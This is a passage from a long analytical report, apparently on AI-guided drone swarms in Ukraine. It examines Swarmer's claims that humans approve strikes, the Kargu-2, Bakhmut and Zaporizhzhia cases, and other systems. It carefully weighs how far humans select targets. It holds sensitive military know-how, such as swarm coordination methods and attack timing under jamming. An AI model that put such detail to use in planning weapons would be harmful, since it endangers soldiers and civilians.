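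In September 2025, alongside the officer's account of the trench, the Journal reported Swarmer's assurance that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The assurance covers whether to strike, but by the officer's account the drones decide when to strike and which of them does it. The assurance is accurate if the operator saw the trench before giving the command. If she gave a standing order, she decided whether to attack before anyone had found a target, and most readers would not understand "pull the trigger" that way. The same month, Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* described the pilots' part as a "hands-off, supervisory role", which suits people who oversee flying drones but is an odd description of someone who marks every target.

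Swarmer announced in February 2026 that it had filed to sell shares to the public. The announcement told investors about autonomous swarm coordination and software that reproduces the performance of skilled pilots "at scale", but it didn't mention a person approving strikes. It described the company in only one paragraph, so the omission is weak evidence of anything except what Swarmer thought would interest investors. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on March 17.

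The statements from the spring of 2026 are the hardest to reconcile. On May 1 Kryzhanivska published Kupriienko's description of ten drones searching an area for tanks and striking them. That month Fink told AFP that technology was "definitely not at the point" where Swarmer could trust it to decide "what's a valid target". According to The Standard, he also said the company didn't want its systems to make that decision. He described two procedures, one in which pilots attack by hand and one in which they select targets that the drones then strike. In both, pilots approve each target, and he did not mention the kill box.

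Fink was Swarmer's chief executive in the United States, and Kupriienko was chief executive of the whole company. Their statements may differ because Fink was describing what Ukrainian units were using and Kupriienko what the software could do, but neither drew that distinction. Kupriienko could also reply that a person who orders attacks on tanks in a certain area has already decided which targets are valid. If so, Fink's promise is weaker than it sounds, because it would allow software to judge each object.

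Fink repeated the stricter version in September in *NATO Drones*, an article written with Westlake for the Center for European Policy Analysis (Fink and Westlake, 2026). They ask readers to picture a Ukrainian command center where the operator studies what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision. The scene illustrates their argument that NATO should adopt such software and isn't an account of a particular mission. They also warn that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor information.

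That warning raises the question of what Swarmer's drones do if the link fails after they find a target but before the operator confirms it. The operator keeps the promised final decision only if the drones circle or fly home instead of going ahead under their original order. Kryzhanivska reports Kupriienko's view that designers must prepare a swarm for lost communications and many other failures, but neither founder has said publicly what Swarmer's drones do in this case.

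The founders have also been inconsistent about stopping an attack. Kupriienko told The Vertical Space podcast that an operator could step in and fly a strike herself. According to an interview that Kryzhanivska summarizes, he also said that operators cannot intervene with a swarm. He had explained in the podcast that a pilot can rescue one drone that goes wrong, but nobody can take over 25 at once. Recalling the whole group with one order would be much easier, and the red button in the first version did something similar for a single drone. There is no public information on whether later versions have such a button for a swarm.

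The different procedures explain most of the disagreement between the statements, but they don't make the broadest ones true. "Always confirmed by humans" is correct for attacks by hand and for seek and hit. It is correct for the kill box only if confirming an area counts as confirming whatever the drones later find there. The officer's account is compatible with everything the founders have said if someone looked at the trench first, but if nobody did, it contradicts, at least for 2025, Fink's claim that the software doesn't judge targets.

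Both founders have also left open the possibility that the human role will change. Fink's "not at the point" refers to the technology as it is now. Kupriienko gives a psychological reason for human involvement as well as a safety one. Soldiers are used to flying each drone themselves, and marking the targets gives them a "sense of control" over a system they don't yet trust. If human involvement is partly meant to reassure soldiers, armies may ask for less of it as their soldiers become more comfortable with the software.

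### What counts as a combat mission

Swarmer's best-known figure is 100,000 combat missions. In September 2025, Kupriienko gave Defense One a figure of more than 70,000 operations. By October 13, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) was reporting over 82,000 combat missions. In February 2026, the company announced more than 100,000, counted from April 2024, and Fink and Westlake gave the same figure at the end of September.

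These numbers don't grow steadily. The count rose by about 12,000 in roughly a month in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate it would have passed 200,000 by September 2026. Swarmer may have kept using a round number that was still true, or soldiers may have been using the software less. The wording also changed, from missions the technology had "completed" in February to missions the software had "supported" in September, which could include flights in which it played a minor part.

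None of these statements defines "mission". Soldiers have used the software to lay mines as well as to attack, and Kupriienko also lists reconnaissance, deliveries and checking the damage after a strike. An attack by three drones could count as one mission or three. Because Swarmer mainly licenses its software to drone manufacturers, the total might also include drones flying alone that use the software to navigate.

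Most of the 70,000 missions the company counted were probably not swarm attacks. The officer's unit had used the software a little over a hundred times when the total was 70,000. If his unit was typical and every mission was a group attack like his, about 700 units must have been doing the same, or about 230 if each of three drones counted as a mission. Either number would mean the practice was widespread, yet the Journal's report presented regular swarm attacks as something analysts had not known about. His unit may instead have used the software unusually little, but that is less likely.

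Ukrainian officials also describe swarms as rare. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, told AFP in May 2026 that drone swarms were "in the testing phase". Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, said such projects existed and were growing but weren't large-scale. A Ukrainian colonel named Pavlenko told Janes that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet". He defined swarming as coordinated strikes without an operator's involvement, so he might not have counted the trench attack. Officials may also have had reason to play down their capabilities to keep them secret, as Tsvok hinted when he said there was a lot he couldn't discuss.

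Kupriienko sounded less certain in June 2025, when the host of The Vertical Space asked him whether anyone was already using swarms as he defined them. He said he hadn't seen any, though some secret service might be using them, and spoke of immature technologies that his company still struggled with. He was probably thinking of competitors, but the answer is strange given that the Journal reported three months later that his company's software had been carrying out swarm attacks for much of the past year. Kryzhanivska adds that Swarmer spent the six or seven months before May 2026 preparing its system for operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs. Swarms of that kind were evidently not yet routine when the count passed 100,000.

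American law penalizes companies that mislead investors, so a number in a stock-market announcement deserves more trust than one in a sales brochure. But even if the figure of 100,000 missions is accurate, it gives very little information about swarm attacks, because no public source reports how many of the missions involved several cooperating drones, how many ended in an attack, or how often a person approved the target.

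In September 2025 Kupriienko told Scroll.media that he could not say, without approval from Ukraine's General Staff, how many drones the system combines, and he referred the reporter to the Journal (*Swarmer Raises $15 Million. We Spoke to the Company’s Co-Founder About It*, 2025). Earlier that year he had told The Vertical Space that the software's mathematical limit was 690 drones, but no one has reported flying a swarm anywhere near that size.

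### Approving targets for 3, 25 or 100 drones

With three drones, a person could easily approve each target. In the mission the officer described, a crew of three has one reconnaissance drone to watch and one trench to judge. Looking for twenty seconds, as the earlier calculations assumed, would hardly delay an attack on a fixed position. If the crew used a standing order instead of approving each target, the number of drones wasn't the reason.

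Without the software, three drones need a crew of nine, or three people per drone. The software cuts that to one person per drone by taking over the flying and the coordination between pilots, which are separate tasks from accepting targets. Kupriienko said that even professional pilots never managed to work together in groups of more than three, because they spent too long explaining to one another who would do what. An army could get nearly all of this benefit and still require a person to approve every target.

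Larger swarms make approval harder, partly because there is more video to watch. With the same mix of drones as in the trench attack, a swarm of 25 would have about eight reconnaissance drones and 17 bombers, and a swarm of 100 would have about 33 and 67. One person can't properly watch eight video feeds, let alone 33, so either more people watch or software picks out the images that seem to contain a target. If software does this, the operator still approves each attack but sees only the images it has flagged. She might never see a school next to a truck if the school appeared only in an unflagged image from another drone.

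Speed adds to the difficulty. According to Kupriienko, one advantage for commanders is that several drones already over the target area can strike about ten seconds apart. If an operator spent 20 seconds on each target, keeping up would take two operators.

For 67 targets in one attack that will all disappear within two minutes, an army would need 12 operators. At the old rate of three people per drone, a hundred drones would take a crew of 300. Even with a dozen people who only look at targets, and more to watch the video, the software would remove the need for most of that crew.

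So a shortage of people, the usual argument for swarms, is not a strong argument for letting them choose their own targets. Jamming is a better argument, because extra operators can't approve targets if the drones' images don't reach them, and in Ukraine they often don't. Before launch, a commander can plan the mission so that if she loses contact with 25 armed drones, they either return with their bombs, which wastes the attack, or continue within an area she marked in advance.

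## Attacks reported without an operator after launch

Since 2021, news reports have several times announced the first killing by a drone that selected its own target. The best-known cases are a Turkish-made drone in Libya in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, and a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drones in all three cases could probably find targets without an operator. But nobody has published a recording or log of one selecting and killing a person, and there is little evidence that the drones in any of these cases operated as a swarm.

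### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, pushed back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, who had attacked the capital, Tripoli, a year earlier. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in March 2021, and Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage that made headlines. The panel wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition.

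The Kargu-2 is a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Because the panel wrote "or", its wording doesn't establish which kind of weapon made any particular attack, and its remark about connectivity describes what the programming allowed. A drone that doesn't need a radio link may still have one, and its operator may have used the link to pick the target. The passage doesn't describe any attack by a Kargu-2 with a date, a place and a victim.

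The UN panel didn't clearly report a death either. In a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, James Vincent noted that the panel never said outright that unsupervised robots had killed people, but he took its phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's retreating troops. In the panel's text, the phrase comes right after a sentence about Pantsir S-1 air defense systems, and the rest of its own sentence mentions using those systems in a mode that avoids jamming. The panel was apparently referring to lost air defense vehicles, though their crews may well have died in them. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, also concludes that the UN report does not establish that such weapons killed anyone.

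The specialists Vincent interviewed disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, the researcher who later reviewed the Gaza reports, thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He added that long-range missiles and howitzers had taken part in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to one weapon. Even an eyewitness might not have been able to tell, because, as Kallenborn pointed out, a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not someone is flying it.

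The manufacturer, STM, had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to fixed or moving targets, including people. After the headlines, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told the Japanese news organization Nikkei that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. He knew the product, but he also had a strong commercial reason to deny the story. An operator could press the button after seeing a truck on a screen, or before the drone had started to search. His denial is therefore evidence against the drone attacking without any operator command, but it doesn't establish that a person approved each target.

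Weapons that need no operator after launch are much older than the Kargu-2. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive at any air defense radar it detects. Hardly anything except a military radar produces the signals it looks for. Kallenborn contrasted this with targeting by camera, where faulty software could mistake a child on a street for a soldier. If the Kargu-2 did attack without an operator in Libya, the new element would have been that it targeted people. The panel's passage does not describe the drones sharing information or dividing up targets, so it isn't evidence of a swarm.

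### The "Terminator" test near Bakhmut

New Scientist published a more direct claim on June 10, 2026. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) repeats the magazine's headline. The claim came from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, at a press event organized by the Ukrainian embassy. He said he had supplied the technology for a test two years earlier in which drones hunted Russian soldiers with no human involvement after launch.

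In Kokhanovskyy's account, reported by HuffPost Greece, a Ukrainian unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly 3 to 5 kilometers toward the front in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no link to the drones and saw no video. Piloted drones that the unit sent afterwards to check the area found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

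*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He can't have meant "everything" literally, because recognition software attacks only what it has learned to recognize. But he named no limit on the kind of target within the area, and no account mentions software that could have spared a wounded soldier or a civilian driver. In effect, someone approved a zone with an almost open list of targets and no way to stop the attack. Even the kill box that Swarmer's chief executive described was narrower, because it was for vehicles.

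Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, so his account of what happened at the front is secondhand. He probably knows the technology firsthand, which supports the claim that the drones could attack without an operator. The claim that they killed soldiers is weaker, because there is no recording of the attacks and the unit inferred the deaths from what it later saw through its piloted drones. On a busy front, artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have hit the same men before the inspection, or even before the test. None of the accounts mentions pictures of the area from just before the launch, which would have ruled out a strike before the test.

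The number of targets is little help in judging how well the software worked. Two soldiers and a truck would account for three of the ten drones if one drone hit each target. The other seven may have missed, crashed, found nothing or hit something Kokhanovskyy didn't mention, and each outcome would support a different conclusion about the software.

The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy placed the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a Ukrainian counteroffensive "two years ago", which would mean the middle of 2024. But Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in the summer of 2023, and a year later the Ukrainians were defending Chasiv Yar against Russian attacks. He may have been rounding down from three years or referring to a small local counterattack. Tom's Hardware dates the test to 2024. Without a firm date or the unit's name, outsiders can't compare the story with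 military records or footage from that part of the front.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, and a dramatic story about autonomy might help him sell it. But he volunteered that he wasn't there, that it was a single test and that Ukraine had never used the method widely. Someone inventing a success would probably have left these details out. He may be right about the deaths, but one secondhand account is not enough to confirm them.

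Some retellings dropped the uncertainty. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, calls the deaths confirmed, although it also reports that the inspection took place after the attack and that no video exists. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* is more cautious and describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence to date that such a system has killed soldiers.

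On the available evidence, the ten drones were separate autonomous weapons rather than a swarm, because no account describes them cooperating. They flew to the same area at about the same time, and each may have searched it alone. If so, two could have dived at the truck while a third failed to attack a soldier whom only it had detected. Kokhanovskyy said he had no connection to the drones. They could still have had a radio link with each other, but he didn't mention one.

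### Ukraine's rule on the final stage

Kokhanovskyy said the method had never gone into wider use, which Главком attributes to a Defense Ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Reports differ on how speakers at the embassy event explained the rule. In HuffPost Greece's version, the government forbids using AI in the final stage. In the Ukrainian version, a person has to take part in identifying and confirming the target, while AI can help with everything before that.

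The rule probably concerns the choice of target and allows software to steer, because the Greek version, taken literally, would ban terminal guidance, which Ukrainian units use openly. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report, describes an attack by a pilot with the call sign Lipa on a Russian drone crew in abandoned warehouses near Borysivka. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary attack drones. Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, selected the target and pressed a button. AI controlled the whole final stage, and the drone hit the building even though the radio link failed on the way in.

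The rule's legal form is unclear. UNITED24 Media writes that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, but later in the same article it writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rule is an internal order or a condition in the ministry's contracts. None of these accounts gives the text, number or date of an order, or explains what happens to a unit that breaks it, so the public has to rely on officials, officers and manufacturers to learn what the rule requires.

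Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of the 21st unmanned systems regiment, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and strike targets by themselves. According to Главком, he was not involved in the Bakhmut test. His statement is good evidence of how his regiment wants to work, and is more specific than most official assurances because it mentions selecting targets. But he can't vouch for every other unit, and he was speaking to a foreign magazine that had just heard about a test his government would not normally permit.

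Other reports suggest that practice varies. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told the Times that its software can find and strike a fixed object, such as an oil tank, without a person controlling the drone. UNIAN's *Мы создали монстра*, another summary of the Times report, says that some Ukrainian semi-autonomous weapons can already identify targets without human involvement. Neither report proves that anyone broke the rule. A commander may have chosen the oil tank before takeoff, and the second report mentions only identification.

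Mykhailo Fedorov's statements are harder to reconcile with the rule. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Fedorov, who became defense minister in January 2026 and had left the post by August, said Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks. Either the rule has an exception for tests, or the ministry had stopped applying it strictly. The Bakhmut test may have fallen under a similar exception, if the rule existed at the time.

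Fedorov, the minister responsible for the rule, publicly favored weapons that could one day make lethal decisions. Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци*, a Bulgarian version of a Times profile from his fourth month in office, quotes him calling autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and saying they will protect the countries that have them. The profile also describes resistance in the army, where some commanders thought his plans for robot warfare had little to do with fighting in the trenches.

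Kokhanovskyy said the government was already talking with defense companies about relaxing the restriction. He is the only named source for those talks, and his company could benefit from them, although Fedorov's views make his account plausible. The military argument for relaxing the restriction is again jamming. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, argues in Главком's article that human control is more ethical and, at this stage of the war, still more effective. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that "human-in-the-loop" is an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. His objection applies best to someone who has a few seconds to accept the software's suggestion. It applies less to Lipa, who was attacking a building that another drone had already been watching and had time to make up his own mind.

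### The V2U and its colored wings

Russia's V2U is a small loitering munition that Ukraine's military intelligence service (HUR) described publicly in June 2025, when Russian forces were using it on the front near Sumy, in northeastern Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes HUR's claim that the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and computer vision. It probably navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the ground.

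These parts show that the V2U could run recognition software. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* qualifies its own explanation by saying that whether the drone recognizes targets well enough to attack them depends on the quality of the software. HUR may know more than it has published, but it has not released a log of the drone choosing a target.

Analysts also disagree about whether an operator can control the V2U in flight. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon, partly because the V2Us that Ukraine recovered lacked the components an operator would need to control them. But Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists a modem that works with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence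 reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone*, operators can use that connection to take manual control of the drone.

Russian engineers may have built some V2Us with the modem and others without it, or CSIS may have been referring only to an ordinary radio control link. If a V2U has a modem and network coverage, a person could watch its video and intervene. Without a mobile connection, nobody can approve a target after launch. Describing the V2U as autonomous therefore doesn't establish whether a person chose the target in a given attack.

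V2U drones are more plausibly a swarm than the drones at Bakhmut. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports groups of two to about six. Its evidence that they cooperate comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio who examines Russian drones. HUR did not address whether the drones cooperate.

*Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article republished in Singapore's Straits Times, explains how the drones might cooperate. Each drone has wings of a different color, and the color gives its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the second. The orange drone watches the red one and, if the red one misses, attacks the first target instead. The drones need no radio for this, so jamming can't interrupt it.

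The arrangement fails when a drone loses sight of the one ahead. For example, red, orange and yellow drones might be approaching a radar, a fuel truck and a tent, in that order of importance. If smoke hides the red drone, the orange one treats it as gone, moves up the queue and dives at the radar, which the red drone is also about to hit. The yellow drone is following the orange one, so it moves up too and attacks the truck, and no drone attacks the tent. The Economist warns of this kind of error when it says that a drone can jump the queue and drag its followers along.

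If the description is right, the drones exchange information in a very simple form and reassign targets after a failure, which only just meets the definition of a swarm used here. People would still rank the targets by importance before launch, but the software would decide which object on the ground was the radar. The people would have approved either a zone or only the launch, depending on how tightly the program limits the search.

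The evidence for the method is weaker than the explanation suggests. The colors can be confirmed by examining several wrecks, but the rules behind them can be learned only from the software or by watching repeated attacks. The Economist doesn't say which it relied on. CSIS also mentions visual markings for "swarm-like" coordination, but it and The Economist may be drawing on the same Ukrainian specialists. The paint could also have a more ordinary purpose, such as helping soldiers launch the drones in the right order.

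### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. One of them hit a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that AI had guided the drone. It was a Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model airplane, and not a V2U.

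According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Russian operators had directed the drone to that gas station. On the final approach, software was supposed to find the exact target, probably propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognize. The drone failed to get around the building and never reached the target. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. CSIS's study also attributes civilian casualties to the V2U, but "casualties" can include the wounded.

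Meduza's summary of the Times investigation gives the fullest list of evidence, though some findings are stronger than others. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that Ukrainian air defense commanders first suspected autonomy because of the Nvidia modules and missing antennas. Specialists then examined the wrecks.

| Finding | What it supports | Other explanations |
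|---|---|---|
| No antennas on the drones, and no radio signals from the group of about six | Nobody steered the drones or approved a target in flight | A drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either |
| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drones could run recognition software | The computer may only have handled navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones navigated by sight | None that is more likely, but navigation isn't target selection |
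| Code listing kinds of target to recognize and attack | The designers meant the software to select targets | The function may have been off, or may have failed, on this flight |
| Impact on a building near the station | Something went wrong on the final approach | An error in either recognition or navigation |

The code is the strongest evidence of target selection. The specialists could read it because the computer's memory was unencrypted, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of what it contained. The Times reporters saw the wrecks of two drones from the attack that had not exploded, and photographed the Nvidia module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were Jetson Orins, which independently confirms the hardware but not how it was used. The company said it doesn't sell them in Russia but can't track what resellers do.

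The wreck of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. Part of the case therefore depends on that drone being like the others in its group, which is likely but not certain. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the chip and the apparent lack of an antenna directly to the fatal drone, without stating that assumption.

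People chose the gas station as a target, so the phrase "fully autonomous" in many headlines also overstates the software's role. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had picked gas pumps, propane tanks and army recruitment centers in the city as targets for these drones. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the one that killed the three civilians as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

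If the reports are right, the human role was closer to approving a single target than to approving a zone, but the person made the decision before takeoff and could not change it afterward. The software had to choose where within the site to strike. Under the American directive's definitions, the drone might count as semi-autonomous because an operator had selected the station, but it would count as autonomous if each propane tank is a separate target.

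Nothing suggests that the software selected the three people. They died because someone sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city and it hit a wall. Without a link to the drone, no operator could watch the video and steer around the building, or see people nearby and turn away, whatever the recognition software did. The people who chose the station also had to judge before the launch whether it was a lawful target.

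The group of about six doesn't appear to have been a swarm. The drones sent no radio signals, and nobody has reported that they followed one another by sight, as the V2U is said to do. They came in waves, but planners can arrange that with a launch schedule.

### Russia's position on human control

Neither Meduza nor The Insider includes a Russian explanation of how the drone at the gas station chose its target. Russia set out its general position in a 2019 working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It accepted human control as an important limit on such weapons, but argued that each state should decide what form it takes and that direct control need not be the only option.

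That position would let Russia call the Zaporizhzhia attack controlled, because people had chosen the station and decided what the software should look for. Russia could also call a V2U controlled if its crew had only ranked some kinds of target before launch. Russia promises less than Ukraine, which reportedly requires a person to confirm the target.

CSIS's account of Russian policy is mostly about speed and production. In April 2025 President Vladimir Putin described AI as the defining factor in future weapons and prioritized building Russian-made AI into automated command systems. Russia's official strategies discuss drones and AI mainly as civilian industries, and much of the military work is secret. Nearly everything the public knows about how these Russian drones pick their targets therefore comes from wrecks that Ukrainians have examined. Ukraine has the best access to that evidence,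 but it also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless.

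## Other swarm systems in Ukraine, Europe and China, 2025–2026

The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia flew without a link, so nobody could approve their targets or call them back. Other developers have automated most of the flying but kept a person in contact with the drones. In two Ukrainian systems, one operator runs several armed drones and still decides on each target, and removing that decision would save very little labor. A Swedish company, by contrast, has let software on a single drone choose what to attack.

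### Pasika's circling drones

Pasika (Ukrainian for "apiary"), made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, handles communications, navigation and route planning for FPV drones. The Straits Times reports that the drones find their own way to an area chosen in advance and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they are told to strike targets the operator has identified. If "identified" means that the operator picks out particular objects, then the operator approves each target. An order to hit every vehicle on a road would be closer to approving a zone.

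An operator with the call sign Samosud, from the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, said Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. Pasika's drones wait for orders, but they can strike quickly because they are already near the target when the order comes. If Russian soldiers leave cover 10 kilometers from the launch site, a drone that takes off at that moment and flies at 20 meters a second needs more than eight minutes to reach them. One that is already circling 500 meters away needs 25 seconds. An operator who looks at each target for 20 seconds could send 23 circling drones, one after another, and all of them would strike before the newly launched one arrived.

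Small drones can't circle for long, though, so the commander needs some warning of the assault. Samosud has used the system, but his remark is also about results. He doesn't mention the number of drones, a date or what he saw on his screen before he gave an order.

Pasika only partly meets the definition of a swarm. The drones exchange information, but the published description doesn't show that they divide the targets among themselves. They may use the radio only to avoid collisions, while the operator chooses where each drone goes.

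Sine's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, has described a more independent drone as still to come. In Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, he estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night FPV with target-lock software costs about $700. Leaving aside the cost of pilots, the more expensive drone would have to replace three or four ordinary ones to justify its price. Sine, which would be selling the drone, argues that it could replace up to ten in difficult missions.

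Chulyk estimates that 70 to 80 percent of the present need for autonomy is for a simpler task, reconnaissance. A small camera drone flies itself to an observation point, stays for 30 to 40 minutes and returns. The pilot only aims the camera, so one person can operate several drones and still make every decision about an attack.

### One pilot and five bombers

Lasar's Group, a unit of Ukraine's National Guard, flies heavy bomber drones against targets 35 to 60 kilometers from the launch site. The flight takes more than 25 minutes each way, and a large raid used to need one pilot per drone. The unit now uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. Euromaidan Press took this account from the Ukrainian defense outlet Oboronka.

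The pilot approves each target and apparently also aims each attack, which is more control than Pasika's operator has. A commander may have selected the target before takeoff, but the pilot looks at it again later and has a chance to notice if, for example, an ambulance has since parked there.

This depends on a link that works far behind the front. According to DroneXL (2026), the group attached Starlink satellite terminals to its drones, which let pilots control them over the internet from almost 40 miles (64 kilometers) away. Euromaidan Press doesn't explain what a bomber does if the pilot can't connect when it arrives. For the decision to remain with the pilot, the bomber would have to return without dropping its bombs.

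The five bombers are probably not a swarm. They follow planned routes and attack in turn, which saves the pilot time, but the account doesn't mention any exchange of information between them.

The table uses the flight times to estimate how much labor each step of automation saves. The estimates are based on 25 minutes of flight each way and five minutes over the target, as a reading of "a few minutes". In the third row, which is hypothetical, the pilot looks at a picture for 20 seconds and approves the target, and software does the aiming.

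| What the pilot does | Time per bomber | Time for five bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the whole mission | 55 min | 4 h 35 min |
| Connects to line up the strike | 5 min | 25 min |
| Only approves the target | 20 s | 1 min 40 s |
| Nothing after launch | 0 | 0 |

Automating the journey saves more than four hours of a pilot's time. Also removing human approval, once software can aim, saves another 100 seconds. Removing approval doesn't reduce the crew, because the unit still needs someone to plan the raid and launch the bombers, and that person can spend the 100 seconds on approval. Swarmer's crew savings also came from automating work other than approval.

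The saving is this large because the flights are long and the bombers arrive one at a time, but a staggered raid warns the people under it when the first bomb falls. If all five had to strike at once, one pilot couldn't aim them all, and one person can judge only so many targets before they disappear. An army that wants five simultaneous hits on moving targets might therefore need several people for a few minutes, though still not five pilots for an hour.

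### The Fourth Law's case against swarms

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told AFP in a report carried by The Standard that drone swarms were "totally overhyped" because they make a good science fiction story. He compared the fascination with swarms to an obsession with the italics button in Microsoft Word. He argued that autonomy covers navigation, target selection and the attack itself, and that any drone can use it. His company aims for "massively scalable full autonomy".

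Some of the talk about swarms is hype. At a conference in Lviv, Yury Fedorenko, a military expert, said that everyone he talked to about swarms wanted to know where they were. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that drones use to share data are hard to expand. On March 13, 2026, Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggested that swarms might have played a role, but hundreds of pilots with a good plan could have produced the same effect. In August Militarnyi judged that neither side had yet used true swarms at scale.

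The Fourth Law's current products leave the choice of target to a pilot. Its representative Maksym Savanevskyi told Oboronka that the company favors adding automatic lock-on to cheap drones that armies already have. He said this makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective. The pilot finds the target and flies the drone toward it, and the software helps to hit it. Another product scans the sky for Shaheds and marks them for the pilot of an interceptor drone. Savanevskyi expected Ukrainian companies to have fully automatic Shahed interceptors by the end of the year. A Shahed carries nobody and has no civilian use, so an automatic attack on one is much easier to justify than an automatic attack on a truck.

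None of these products requires the drones to cooperate, and neither does the company's long-term plan. According to The Straits Times, The Fourth Law wants vast numbers of drones that can fly and find targets on their own, and lists target detection and identification among its next challenges. If a thousand drones each searched separately and attacked whatever matched a description, they wouldn't be a swarm, but no person would approve their targets. Pasika's drones communicate with one another but leave more to the operator. Rules that apply only to swarms would therefore not cover the more autonomous drones that The Fourth Law wants.

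Azhnyuk justifies full autonomy by warning that Russia could get it first, and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. This is a reason to move quickly, but it doesn't establish that human approval is what limits the number of drones Ukraine can use. The example of Lasar's Group suggests that flying drones takes far more of people's time than approving their use. Automation also doesn't always save labor. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, which specializes in unmanned systems, warned in Oboronka against autonomy for its own sake. He said that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people.

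Jamming gives Azhnyuk a better argument for removing the operator, but it justifies only a tightly limited mode that takes over when the link fails.

### Nemyx and Altra

Auterion, an American company, has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that let drones navigate and lock on to targets automatically. Its Nemyx app runs on those kits and links drones into a group, which can include models from different manufacturers.

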